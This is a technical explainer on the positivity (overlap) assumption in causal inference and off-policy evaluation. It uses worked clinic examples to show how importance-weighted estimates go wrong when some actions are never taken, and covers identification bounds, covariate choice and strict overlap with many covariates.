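# Positivity and overlap: judging actions that the data rarely or never contain

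## What positivity requires and why data are silent about actions never taken

Positivity, also called overlap, is a condition that data must meet before anyone can judge an action from them alone. It holds when each action under study had some chance of being chosen in every kind of case where an analyst wants to know its effect. Suppose a hospital's doctors gave a new drug to many patients but never to pregnant women. The hospital's records may support an estimate of how other patients respond to the drug. But they contain no pregnant woman who took it, so positivity fails for that group, and any figure for pregnant women has to come from elsewhere.

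Positivity is a standard assumption behind estimates from observational records in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action does. Machine learning relies on it in off-policy evaluation, which uses the logs of one decision rule to predict how another would perform, and where the condition is often called full support. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, argue that many working systems violate it; for example, a film or music service with a large catalogue may give only a small percentage of its titles any chance of being recommended. Randomized experiments satisfy the condition by design, because the investigators give every participant some chance of each treatment, but observational records are not guaranteed to satisfy it.

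### Potential outcomes, policies and the quantity to estimate

Let x be the facts about a case that a decision-maker sees before acting, such as a patient's age and diagnosis. Let a be an action and Y the result. The potential outcome Y(a) is the result the case would have under action a. A patient who could take either of two drugs has two potential outcomes, but the medical record can show only one. Neyman introduced this way of describing effects in 1923 and Rubin later formalized it, as Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) recount in *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* Under an assumption called consistency, the recorded result equals the potential outcome of the action the patient received.

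The logging policy, or behavior policy, is the rule or habit that chose the actions in the data. The propensity, π₀(a | x), is the probability that the logging policy takes action a in a case of kind x. The target policy, π(a | x), is the rule whose results the analyst wants to know. It may be as simple as "give everyone the drug", in which case π is 1 for the drug and 0 for everything else. The value of the target policy is the average result it would produce:

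V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x) E[Y(a) | x]

Here P(x) is the share of cases of kind x, and E[Y(a) | x] is the average potential outcome under action a among those cases. This value is the estimand, the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. It is defined in terms of potential outcomes, but the records contain only observed results, and consistency alone is not enough to determine the estimand from them.

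Unconfoundedness means that among cases of the same kind x, the choice of action is independent of the potential outcomes. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, use a toy study of twenty heart patients to show why this matters. Nine of the twelve patients in critical condition receive a transplant, and so do four of the eight others. Seven of the thirteen transplant patients die, against three of the seven without a transplant, so the operation looks harmful. Yet the death rate among critical patients is two-thirds both with and without a transplant, and among the others it is a quarter in both cases. The transplant makes no difference to the risk of death, and the overall rates differ only because sicker patients received it more often.

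Comparing treatments among patients in the same condition gives the right answer here as long as that condition is the only link between treatment choice and prognosis. No amount of data can confirm this assumption, because checking it would require outcomes that nobody observed. Positivity is easier to examine because an analyst can check whether each group includes patients who received each treatment.

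### Two formulas and the step where each one fails

With these assumptions in place, two formulas turn records into a value, and the University of Washington course *Modern Statistical Learning Methods for Observational Biomedical Data* teaches both. The first is the g-formula, which dates from work by Robins in 1986. It averages results within each group and then combines the groups in their proper proportions. The derivation has two steps:

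E[Y(a) | x] = E[Y(a) | x, a taken] = E[Y | x, a taken]

The first equality holds by unconfoundedness, because the cases of kind x that received a are typical of all cases of kind x. The second holds by consistency. Putting the result into the definition of the value gives

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x) E[Y | x, a taken]

and every term on the right comes from the records. In the heart study, 40% of patients are non-critical and 60% critical, so the risk of death if everyone had a transplant is 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.5. The same sum gives 0.5 if nobody had one.

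The first equality requires positivity. If nobody of kind x ever received a, the average result among cases of kind x that received a is undefined, because it is a total of zero divided by a count of zero. *Positivity* (2022) locates the failure at the same step, because the conditional average is undefined when the people in question could not have taken the action.

The second formula is importance weighting, also known as inverse propensity scoring or inverse probability weighting. It starts from the g-formula and both multiplies and divides each term by the propensity:

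V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × E[Y | x, a taken]

The ratio in the square brackets is the importance weight. P(x) × π₀(a | x) is how often each pair of case and action appears in the records, so the whole expression is the average of weight times result over the recorded cases. An analyst with n records multiplies each result by its weight, adds up the products and divides by n. In the heart study, an untreated non-critical patient had a propensity of 0.5 and counts as two people, and an untreated critical patient had a propensity of 0.25 and counts as four. The one death in the first group becomes two and the two deaths in the second become eight, for a total of ten deaths among twenty patients, the same 0.5 as before.

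This time the trouble lies in the division. Where the propensity is zero and the target policy would take the action, the weight is a positive number over zero. The formal condition follows directly: π₀(a | x) must be above zero for every x that occurs and every a with π(a | x) above zero. (Strict overlap is a stronger version in which the propensities must also stay above a fixed floor, such as 0.1.)

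The two failures look different in practice. An analyst who fills in the g-formula from a table of group averages will reach an empty cell and have to stop. A program that computes the importance-weighted average never divides by zero, because it calculates weights only for actions in the log, all of which had propensities above zero. It returns a number with no warning. Hernán and Robins show that, under unconfoundedness, this number is the average potential outcome among the kinds of case that could receive the action, multiplied by their share of the population, because the remaining cases add nothing to the sum.

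### A clinic with a gap in its records

For example, a clinic has two treatments, A and B. Mild cases make up 70% of its patients, and doctors assign them A or B by tossing a fair coin. The other 30% are severe cases and always receive B. Only severity affects the choice, so unconfoundedness holds, and the analyst knows every propensity exactly.

| Patients | Treatment | Propensity | Share of all patients | Recovery rate |
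|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 0.5 | 35% | 0.8 |
| Mild | B | 0.5 | 35% | 0.7 |
| Severe | B | 1 | 30% | 0.5 |
| Severe | A | 0 | none | unknown |

The value of the target policy, "always A", is the recovery rate the clinic would see if every patient received A. If q is the recovery rate of severe patients under A, this value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × q, or 0.56 + 0.3q.

Suppose that in one world every severe patient would recover under A, so q is 1 and the value of "always A" is 0.86. In another world, no severe patient would recover under A, so q is 0 and the value is 0.56. The clinic's doctors behave identically in both worlds and never give A to a severe patient, so the records show the same mix of patients, the same treatments and the same recovery rates in each row of the table. No statistical test can tell the two worlds apart, however many records there are, because a test can only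 detect differences that appear in the data.

Statisticians call a quantity identified when unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine a single value for it. In Cai and colleagues' formulation, any two possible states of affairs that differ in the effect must also differ in the distribution of the observed data. The two worlds violate this condition, so the value of "always A" is not identified. The records still limit it to between 0.56 and 0.86, and an analyst can report that range as a result. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about severe patients, for example that A outperforms B by the same margin for them as for mild patients. That would put q at 0.6 and the value at 0.74. A doctor who knows how A works may have good grounds for this assumption, but the clinic's records provide no evidence for or against it.

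An older proof from machine learning has the same structure. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, consider a system that sees an input of 0 or 1 with equal probability and picks the action with the same number. The target policy always picks the other action. They construct two sets of rewards that are the same for every input-action pair the system produces and different for every pair it avoids. Values can range from 0 to 1, and the target policy is worth 0 under one set and 1 under the other, so the logs cannot narrow down its value at all.

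In this construction, the system takes each action half the time, so an analyst who only counted actions would see plenty of both and conclude that the data were fine. The same mistake is possible with the clinic's records, since 35% of all patients receive A. The analyst has to count actions within each kind of case. Langford and colleagues also prove that an estimate from the logs converges to the right value if the choice of action ignores the current input and each action keeps appearing in at least a constant fraction of rounds. This holds even when the system follows a fixed schedule and uses no randomness.

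### Three answers from the same records

An analyst who runs importance weighting on the clinic's records will still get an estimate, but it will depend on choices that seem like minor implementation details.

In a sample of 1,000 patients with exactly the proportions in the table, 350 mild patients received A, of whom 280 recovered and 70 did not. Each of these 350 patients has a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2. Everyone who received B has a weight of 0, because the target policy never gives B. With recovery scored as 1 and failure as 0, the weighted total is 280 × 2 = 560, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.56.

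Suppose a second analyst scores a recovery as 0 and a failure as −1, then adds 1 at the end to convert the result to a recovery rate. The weighted total is now 70 × 2 × (−1) = −140. Dividing by 1,000 gives −0.14, and adding 1 gives 0.86.

A third analyst normalizes the weights, dividing by their sum instead of by the number of patients. The weights add up to 700, so the estimate is 560 / 700 = 0.8 under either scoring. Statisticians call this popular version the Hájek estimator, and *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) uses it for learning from logs. According to *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026), it has lower variance than plain importance weighting but introduces a bias that vanishes as the data grow. The bias is guaranteed to vanish only under positivity. In the clinic, the normalized estimate settles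 at 0.8 however many patients there are, while the truth may be 0.86 or 0.56.

Each calculation amounts to an unstated guess about q. The alternative policy "always B" is a useful comparison because both mild and severe patients receive B.

| Calculation | "Always A" | "Always B" | Implied recovery of severe patients under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery 1, failure 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Recovery 0, failure −1, then add 1 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1 |
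| Normalized weights | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

The three calculations agree for "always B" because the weights average 1 when support is complete, so subtracting a constant that the analyst added to every score removes it exactly. For "always A" the weights average only 0.7. Plain importance weighting in effect gives the missing 30% of patients a score of zero, which means failure on the first analyst's scale and recovery on the second's. On a scale where recovery is 11 and failure is 10, the same procedure yields a recovery rate of −2.44 once the analyst subtracts the 10. A negative rate would alert someone to the problem, but 0.56 and 0.86 both look reasonable.

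Normalizing removes the dependence on the scale but assumes that severe patients would do as well on A as mild patients do. Since severe patients do worse than mild ones on B, that assumption is probably optimistic. The 0.8 is correct only as a measure of how mild patients fare on A.

The choice of scale can also reverse a decision. The first analyst would conclude that "always B" is better than "always A" by 8 percentage points, and the second that "always A" is better by 22. Hernán and Robins warn against such comparisons even under unconfoundedness, because the two averages describe different groups of people. In the first analyst's figures, the number for B covers the whole clinic, while the number for A includes recoveries from mild patients only.

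### The size of the bias

Sachdeva and colleagues give a general formula for this error. Write U(x) for the set of unsupported actions in a case of kind x, the ones with a propensity of zero, and δ(x, a) for the true average reward of action a in that case. Then the bias of importance weighting is

bias = −Σₓ P(x) Σ π(a | x) δ(x, a), with the inner sum over the actions in U(x)

The bias of the inverse-propensity-weighted estimate is minus the expected reward that the target policy would collect from unsupported actions. For supported actions, the propensity in the weight cancels against the frequency of the action in the log, so the estimate includes their reward correctly on average. Unsupported actions never appear in the log, so the estimate omits their reward. Subtracting the true value from the expected estimate therefore leaves the omitted reward with a minus sign.

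With recovery scored as 1 and failure as 0, the bias in the clinic is −0.3q. It is zero if A fails every severe patient and −0.3 if A cures them all. With scores of 0 and −1, the average reward of A for severe patients is q − 1, and the bias becomes 0.3 × (1 − q), which makes the estimate too optimistic. An analyst cannot use either formula to correct the estimate, because both depend on q, which is missing from the data.

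Variance, unlike this error, shrinks with more data. For the first analyst, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.028 with 1,000 patients and about 0.003 with 100,000. The larger sample narrows the 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.50–0.62 to roughly 0.55–0.57, but if A cures every severe patient, the true value is 0.86. More data would then make the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate. Techniques that limit large weights don't reduce this error either, because the severe patients have no weight in the estimate.

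The bias does more damage when someone uses the estimates to pick the best of several policies. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a problem in which rewards lie between −1 and 0. A good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7, but the bad policy takes unsupported actions with a total probability of 0.6, which they call its support divergence. One possibility is that each unsupported action earns −1. These actions then account for −0.6 of the bad policy's value, and its other actions for −0.1. Importance weighting omits the −0.6 and estimates the bad policy's value at −0.1, the same as the good policy's, so the selection may return either one even with unlimited data. If the support divergence is 0.65 and the unsupported actions still earn −1, the bad policy's estimate rises to −0.05 and the selection returns the bad policy.

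When zero is the best possible reward, a policy gains by choosing actions that the log does not cover. When rewards run from 0 to 1, untried actions look worthless instead. Sachdeva and colleagues also saw this effect when they trained policies on logs with missing actions. Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 does not change which policy is best, but it sharply worsened the policies that plain importance weighting selected.

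## Working out which actions the question needs covered

A gap in the records matters only if answering the question requires the missing data. The clinic never gave A to severe patients, which rules out an estimate for "always A" but doesn't affect several other quantities. The first step of an analysis is therefore to list every pair of case and action that the estimand uses and look for each pair in the records.

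The average effect of A over B compares a clinic where everyone receives A with one where everyone receives B, so estimating it requires data on both treatments for both kinds of patient. The effect on the treated covers only the patients who received A. The records show how those patients did on A, so the analyst only has to find similar patients who received B. Estimating a policy's value requires data only on the actions that the policy would take.

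| Quantity | Pairs it uses | Answer from the clinic's records |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of A over B | A and B for mild and severe patients | between −0.08 and 0.22 |
| Effect on patients who received A | A and B for mild patients | 0.10 |
| Effect on patients who received B | A and B for mild and severe patients | between −0.18 and 0.28 |
| Value of "A for mild, B for severe" | A for mild patients, B for severe patients | 0.71 |

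All of these answers come from the same records. The effect on patients who received A has an exact value because all of them were mild. The patients who received B include every severe case, so the effect on them depends on the unknown recovery rate q.

### Questions that stay within the records

The general condition, as in importance weighting, is that every action the target policy might take must have a positive propensity. Wen, Marcus and Young (2023) call this generalized positivity in *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*. The more familiar definition, which requires treated and untreated people in every group, is the special case for questions about giving everyone the same treatment.

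Their example is PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. Some groups of men almost never start it, so records can't support a comparison of "everyone takes PrEP" with "nobody does". Health officials may care more about a modest rise in uptake. Kennedy proposed modeling such a rise by multiplying each person's odds of treatment by a fixed number. Odds of zero stay at zero, so the new policy never takes an action that the old one ruled out, and generalized positivity holds whatever the records look like. In the clinic, doubling the odds of A would raise its probability from 1/2 to 2/3 for mild patients and leave it at zero for severe ones. The recovery rate would rise from 0.675 to about 0.687.

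Wen and colleagues prefer a variant that reduces at-risk people's probability of going untreated by a chosen factor. They argue that it is easier to explain to clinicians, but it loses part of the guarantee. If nobody in an at-risk group started PrEP in the data, halving the group's probability of going untreated would put half of the group on it.

*Positivity* points out that if there is no overlap at all, so that no kind of case had a choice of actions, the records identify only the average result under existing practice.

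### Why a pair is missing

When a pair that the estimand uses is absent from the data, the next step is to find out why. The four main causes differ in how much collecting more data could help.

| Cause | Example | Propensity | Would more records of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible by nature | Pregnancy in people without a uterus | 0 | No |
| Forbidden by rule | Clot-dissolving treatment more than 24 hours after a stroke | 0, or slightly above if people break the rule | Only through rare exceptions |
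| Never done by habit | A software tool that a system may use but never selects | 0 while the habit lasts | No, unless the habit changes |
| Missing by chance | A treatment that 1 in 100 similar patients receive, in a sample of 15 | Above 0 | Yes |

The stroke rule comes from *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers. The software case comes from *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026), a working paper on systems that choose among tools. Li stresses that permission does not imply overlap, since a system may have been allowed to use a tool for years and never done so.

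True zero probabilities are rarer than these examples suggest. In *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited*, Labrecque, Poole and Stang (2025) report struggling to think of people with absolutely no chance of an exposure. Doctors sometimes give a drug to a patient who should never have it. *Positivity* notes that this happens with penicillin and patients with a penicillin allergy, but still treats the case as a structural violation. A handful of medical errors would be a poor basis for estimating the effect, and few people would want to know it.

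Data can also lack an action because the records predate it. Nobody could receive a COVID vaccine in 2019, for example, and using later records solves this. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compares two drugs for multiple sclerosis, natalizumab and fingolimod. Including patients from before fingolimod was available moved the results further from the main analysis than any other choice the investigators examined.

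The literature has several names for these gaps. Structural, deterministic and theoretical violations are all cases where nature or a rule makes the propensity zero. A habit without exceptions has the same effect on identification, although nothing forces the zero. In random and stochastic violations, the action was possible but nobody in the sample happened to receive it. "Practical violation" is a little broader. *A nonparametric super-efficient estimator of the average treatment effect* (2019) uses it for any small estimated propensity where the condition holds in theory, so it also covers groups with one or two treated patients. "Strict" needs the most care because it has several meanings. Strict overlap is different from strict positivity, which in work on causal diagrams means that every combination of values of all the variables has a positive probability. Some writers also call a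 structural gap a strict violation.

The records alone often can't show why an action is missing. *Positivity* gives an example with 246 people, in which everyone in one group of 15 was treated. In one version of the example, people in this group cannot go untreated, and in the other, each has a 1% chance of going untreated. Even with that 1% chance, all 15 would be treated about 86% of the time, so the lack of untreated people is hardly evidence for either version. Telling the two apart requires knowing how people came to be treated.

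If each person in the group has a 1% chance of being untreated, collecting more data will eventually provide an untreated person. The group would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of including at least one, which means a study of roughly 4,900 people at the same proportions. If the chance is zero, a larger study still won't include any. More data also won't fill every gap when the covariates include a continuous measurement such as exact age, because new patients keep arriving with values that nobody else has.

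### Covariates that create a gap or hide one

The analyst defines the kinds of case by choosing which covariates to adjust for. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* specifies that positivity has to hold only within the groups needed for unconfoundedness. Adjusting for any other variable can create a gap in coverage.

Suppose the clinic had recorded the result of each coin toss. Among mild patients, heads always led to A and tails always to B. If an analyst adjusts for the coin as well as severity, every propensity is 0 or 1, and no group contains both treatments. The coin affects recovery only through the treatment, so the analyst can leave it out without introducing confounding. Doing so restores the propensity of 0.5.

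If the analyst drops severity, however, every patient appears to have had a 35% chance of A, and the gap disappears from the table. The comparison is then 0.80 for A against 0.61 for B, but much of the 0.19 difference arises because all the severe patients ended up in the B group. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, list using a smaller set of covariates among the possible responses to sparse data. They describe all such responses as giving up closeness to the original question in exchange for identifiability. Unlike dropping the coin, dropping severity involves that sacrifice.

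Epidemiologists argued about a version of this problem in the 1980s. Some wanted studies to exclude anyone who could not have had the exposure, such as men in a study of oral contraceptives. This proposal became known as the exposure potential restriction rule. The participants concluded that exclusion improves validity only if the reason people could not be exposed is a confounder. Labrecque and colleagues agree, and add that exclusion can reduce validity.

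In one set of simulations, no man could have the exposure and 69% of women had it. The exposure multiplied the risk of the outcome by 1.3. A second variable, C, raised both the chance of exposure and the risk of the outcome. Each analysis used 1,000 simulated studies of 10,000 people each.

| Situation | Estimated risk ratio, everyone | Estimated risk ratio, women only |
|---|---|---|
| Sex affects the outcome; analyst adjusts for C | 1.64 | 1.30 |
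| Sex does not affect the outcome; analyst adjusts for C | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Sex affects the outcome; analyst ignores C | 1.81 | 1.67 |
| Sex does not affect the outcome; analyst ignores C | 1.45 | 1.67 |

When sex affects the outcome, excluding men reduces the bias. When it doesn't and the analyst has accounted for C, excluding men leaves the estimate at 1.30 but makes it less precise. If the analyst ignores C instead, excluding men increases the bias (last row). Men are unexposed whatever their value of C, so including them weakens the link between exposure and C. Among women alone, that link is stronger, and ignoring C therefore causes more bias. Statisticians call this bias amplification.

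Men can serve as a comparison group here even if nobody wants to know how the exposure would affect them. Labrecque and colleagues hold that the target population must consist of people who could have been either exposed or unexposed. Unexposed men help to estimate how women would fare without the exposure, provided that sex is irrelevant to that outcome. Trials that use untreated patients from before a drug existed as controls rely on the same reasoning.

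It is hard to know that a variable is irrelevant. An analyst might check by comparing unexposed men with unexposed women, hoping to find the same risk. But if C is a confounder, unexposed women disproportionately have low values of C, while unexposed men are a cross-section of all men. The two groups would then differ in risk even if sex had no effect. So the check works only when there is no confounding, and otherwise the analyst has to decide from knowledge of the subject.

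### What causal diagrams add

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and theorems show which effects an analyst can compute from a given diagram. Most of these theorems assume strict positivity, which the clinic violates and few real datasets satisfy. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) shows that without any positivity, no effect is identifiable if the treatment influences the outcome, directly or through other variables. For ordinary adjustment, though, it is enough that each group had some chance of the treatment.

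Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, work out which probabilities have to be positive for a given formula to be valid. Often several formulas give the same effect under strict positivity but have different requirements.

One of their examples can be pictured as a hospital with three wards. The ward determines how likely a patient is to get a drug, and it is associated with severity. Severity affects recovery, while the ward has no effect of its own. Adjusting for either variable would remove the confounding. But if one ward never uses the drug, adjusting for ward fails because that ward has no treated patients, while adjusting for severity still works as long as the other two wards have patients of every severity. In this diagram, severity cannot fail where ward succeeds, because if every ward uses the drug, every severity level will include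 treated patients. An analyst with a choice should therefore prefer the variable closer to the outcome, as in the coin toss example.

Another example uses the front-door formula, which applies when a treatment acts only through a measured intermediate step. Suppose A and B work entirely by normalizing a blood marker, A in 90% of patients and B in 60%. Suppose also that severe patients on B recover 70% of the time if their marker becomes normal and 20% if it does not, which matches their overall rate of 0.5. Then severe patients on A would recover at a rate of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65, and the value of "always A" is 0.755. The front-door formula gives the same 0.755 using data on treatment, marker and recovery, without severity.

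The missing information comes from the diagram. By drawing no arrow from severity to the marker, the analyst assumes that A normalizes the marker in severe patients as often as in mild ones. The clinic has never observed this. A pharmacologist may have good reasons to believe it, and the analyst should present the 0.755 as depending on those reasons.

Hwang and colleagues also provide an algorithm that returns a formula and conditions under which it is valid. The conditions are sufficient, so an effect may still be identifiable when they fail. Finding conditions that are also necessary remains an open problem, according to *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026). A 2019 proof by Lee and colleagues was supposed to settle when an algorithm finds every identifiable effect, but *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) argues that the proof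 leaves out the positivity assumption and no longer holds once that assumption is imposed.

### Differences between policies that share a gap

A decision-maker who is choosing between two policies needs the difference between their values and may not need either value. Take "A for everyone" and "B for mild, A for severe". Both give severe patients the untested treatment:

value of "A for everyone" = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3q = 0.56 + 0.3q

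value of "B for mild, A for severe" = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3q = 0.49 + 0.3q

The difference is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, whatever A does for severe patients. An analyst who reported each value separately would give ranges of 0.56 to 0.86 and 0.49 to 0.79. These overlap heavily, so a reader might conclude that the records don't show which policy is better, when the first is better by exactly 7 percentage points.

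Li states the general rule. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two policies, let results lie between l and u, and let U(x) again be the unsupported actions for a case of kind x. With no further assumptions about the unsupported actions, the difference in value is identified exactly when both policies give each of them the same probability. Otherwise it lies in a range of width

W = (u − l) × Σₓ P(x) Σ |π₁(a | x) − π₂(a | x)|, with the inner sum over the actions in U(x)

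The proof applies the two-worlds argument from the clinic to each unsupported action on which the policies differ. Where the policies agree, the action's contribution cancels. "Always A" and "always B" choose different actions for all of the severe patients, who make up 30% of the total, so W is 0.3, the distance from −0.08 to 0.22. Li presents the proposition as a special case of established reasoning about missing support.

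To test it, Li used 1,930 public tasks in which a system must pick the right software function for a request or abstain. The correct answers were known, but Li revealed only the result of one randomly chosen action per task. In one setting, Li also withheld a quarter of the functions from the log. Li compared a simple word-matching selector with three alternatives over five runs.

| Alternative to word matching | Runs where the difference was identified | Average width of the range |
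|---|---|---|
| Learned selector | 0 of 5 | 0.1315 |
| Learned selector that abstains when its choice lacks support | 0 of 5 | 0.2111 |
| Learned selector that falls back on word matching | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The log could not identify the separate values of both selectors in any of these runs. Abstaining widened the range, because it breaks the cancellation wherever both selectors would have picked the same unsupported function. The third alternative follows the learned selector only where the two selectors agree or where both choices have support, and otherwise keeps the word-matching choice. Its range has zero width by construction, so the five successes confirm that the method works as the algebra implies.

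Sampling error remains even when the width is zero. Li's test sets held only 57 to 132 tasks each, and the cautious lower bound on the improvement was at or below zero in all 15 runs on the public tasks, so no run was enough to establish that the new selector was better. Knowing the difference also doesn't establish whether the shared action is a good choice. In the clinic, "A for everyone" beats "B for mild, A for severe" by 0.07, but if A cures fewer than half of the severe patients, both are worse than "A for mild, B for severe".

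## Overlap when many covariates are adjusted for

The clinic's analyst had to adjust for only one covariate, severity. A hospital database may hold thousands. An analyst who doesn't know which of them influenced the doctors has good reason to adjust for them all, because a longer list is more likely to include every confounder. But a longer list also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) argue in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that overlap is a stronger assumption in such studies than investigators probably realize.

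Suppose half of a large group of patients receive a drug, and their records contain many yes-or-no facts. Each fact is true of 55% of treated patients and 45% of untreated ones, and the facts are independent of one another within each group. One fact only weakly predicts who got the drug, because a patient for whom it is true has a propensity of 0.55. But each true fact multiplies the odds of treatment by 11/9 and each false one divides them by 11/9, so many facts together can predict treatment much better than one.

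| Facts in the adjustment | Accuracy of the best possible guess about treatment | Patients with a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 100% |
| 11 | 63% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 84% | 52% |
| 400 | 98% | 7% |

Positivity holds in every row, since no propensity reaches 0 or 1. Strict overlap with a floor of 0.1 fails once there are eleven or more facts. With two options, a floor of 0.1 for each also means a ceiling of 0.9, and a patient for whom all eleven facts are true has a propensity just above 0.9. Only about one treated patient in 700 is in this group, so the violation hardly matters with eleven facts. With 400 facts, nearly every patient is almost certain either to get the drug or not to get it.

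### Why precise estimates need a floor

Positivity is enough to identify an average effect, but it doesn't guarantee that a sample of realistic size can estimate it well. Hahn (1998), in *On the Role of the Propensity Score in Efficient Semiparametric Estimation*, derived a limit on precision called the efficiency bound. Write e(x) for the propensity of treatment, σ₁²(x) and σ₀²(x) for the variance of results among cases of kind x with and without treatment, τ(x) for the average effect in those cases and τ for the average effect overall. With n records, the variance of any well-behaved estimator that makes no assumptions about the shape of the outcome or propensity functions is, in large samples, at least

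V = (1/n) × E[ σ₁²(x) / e(x) + σ₀²(x) / (1 − e(x)) + (τ(x) − τ)² ]

The propensities are in the denominators, so a few kinds of case with tiny propensities can dominate the sum. Suppose the clinic's doctors did sometimes give A to severe patients, and 60% of those patients recovered. If half the severe patients received A, the smallest achievable standard error for the value of "always A" would be about 0.019 with 1,000 patients. If only 1% received A, the standard error would be about 0.086, and the clinic would need roughly 20 times as many patients for the same precision.

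When propensities can come arbitrarily close to zero, the bound can be arbitrarily large. Khan and Tamer (2010), in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, showed that a quantity whose identification depends on unlimited weights cannot be estimated at the usual rate, at which four times as much data halves the error. An estimator may still do well on a particular dataset, but the analyst loses the uniform guarantee, which holds for every distribution the assumptions allow. The theory behind many modern estimators, including those that use machine learning to adjust for many covariates, therefore assumes strict overlap, although the effect on the treated requires only the ceiling on propensities.

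### What a floor of 0.1 implies about the covariates

A floor looks like a condition on each individual case, but D'Amour and colleagues show that it also limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ as a whole. Let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the shares of treated and untreated cases that are of kind x. If half of all cases receive treatment, Bayes' theorem gives

p₁(x) / p₀(x) = e(x) / (1 − e(x))

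A floor of 0.1 keeps e(x) between 0.1 and 0.9, so this likelihood ratio stays between 1/9 and 9. Its average among untreated cases is 1. With that average and range, its variance among those cases is at most (1 − 1/9) × (9 − 1), or about 7.11.

This limits how far apart the treated and untreated means of any covariate can be. The treated mean minus the untreated mean equals the covariance, among untreated cases, between the covariate and the likelihood ratio. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the likelihood ratio's standard deviation is at most √7.11, or 2.67. The means therefore differ by at most 2.67 times the covariate's standard deviation among untreated cases.

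For a single covariate, 2.67 standard deviations is hardly a restriction. But the same limit applies to any weighted combination of covariates, including the one that best separates the two groups. If the covariates are independent and each has a variance of 1, the squared differences in means add up to at most 7.11, however many covariates there are. Twenty-eight covariates that each differed by half a standard deviation would nearly reach that total. The average difference per covariate is therefore at most 2.67 / √p, where p is the number of covariates. That is 0.27 standard deviations with 100 covariates and 0.027 with 10,000. Chance alone produces average imbalances of about 0.027 in a randomized trial of 3,600 people, so an analyst who assumes this floor with 10,000 independent covariates is assuming that doctors' choices left the groups nearly as balanced as a coin toss would have.

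Correlation between covariates loosens the limit. If 10,000 measurements all reflect how ill a patient is, they behave more like one covariate than like 10,000. The general formula multiplies the limit on the average difference by the square root of the covariance matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the variation along the direction where it is greatest. The limit still shrinks toward zero unless this eigenvalue grows, in both groups, in proportion to the number of covariates.

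The floor also limits how accurately anyone can predict treatment. With propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, even the best possible classifier, which picks the more likely option for each case, is right at most 90% of the time. The table's 98% accuracy with 400 facts is therefore incompatible with the floor. The floor also caps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio among treated cases, at 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This divergence measures how much evidence the covariates provide about treatment, and it is the sum of the new information that each covariate adds to the ones before it. With 10,000 covariates, the average covariate can add at most 0.00018 nats.

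All of these limits concern the population, so collecting more records of the same kind doesn't relax them.

Strict overlap is even more restrictive for normally distributed covariates, because it holds only if they have exactly the same distribution in both groups. If a covariate x has a variance of 1 in both groups and a mean of 0 among untreated cases and 0.1 among treated ones, the log odds of treatment are 0.1x − 0.005. These increase without limit as x does, so the propensity eventually passes any ceiling below 1. Failing strict overlap can still be harmless, since the propensity in this example reaches 0.9 only at 22 standard deviations above the untreated mean, and nobody is that far out.

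The total imbalance matters more. With independent normal covariates of unit variance and half of all cases treated, the average of 1/e(x) is 1 + (1 + exp(D)) / 2, where D is the sum of the squared differences in means between treated and untreated cases. If the means of a hundred covariates each differ by 0.1 standard deviations, D is 1 and the average is 2.9, compared with 2 in a trial that treats half its participants. If they each differ by 0.3, D is 9 and the average is about 4,050. The efficiency bound is still finite, but the analyst would need around 2,000 times as many records as the trial for the same precision.

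### Assumptions that make overlap easier to satisfy

An analyst who wants to keep many covariates can add an assumption about what determines treatment. A balancing score is a summary of the covariates that contains all their information about treatment, so cases with the same summary have the same propensity. If the floor holds given the summary, it also holds given all the covariates. In a sparse model, for example, five covariates out of 10,000 determine the propensity, so adjusting for the other 9,995 does not move it closer to 0 or 1. In a latent-class model, the chance of treatment depends on an unrecorded type, such as a patient's care program, and the covariates only help predict that type.

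The propensity is a balancing score, but adjusting for it instead of the full list of covariates does not improve overlap, because strict overlap is already a bound on the propensity. Overlap becomes easier to satisfy if we assume that something simpler determines treatment. That assumption fails in a hospital where a detailed protocol uses the whole list to dictate treatment. It also weakens the case for having a long list. If only five covariates affect treatment, only those five can be confounders, and adjusting for the other 9,995 does not make unconfoundedness more believable. D'Amour and colleagues warn that assuming both unconfoundedness and a simple treatment model restricts the confounders in ways that may not be plausible.

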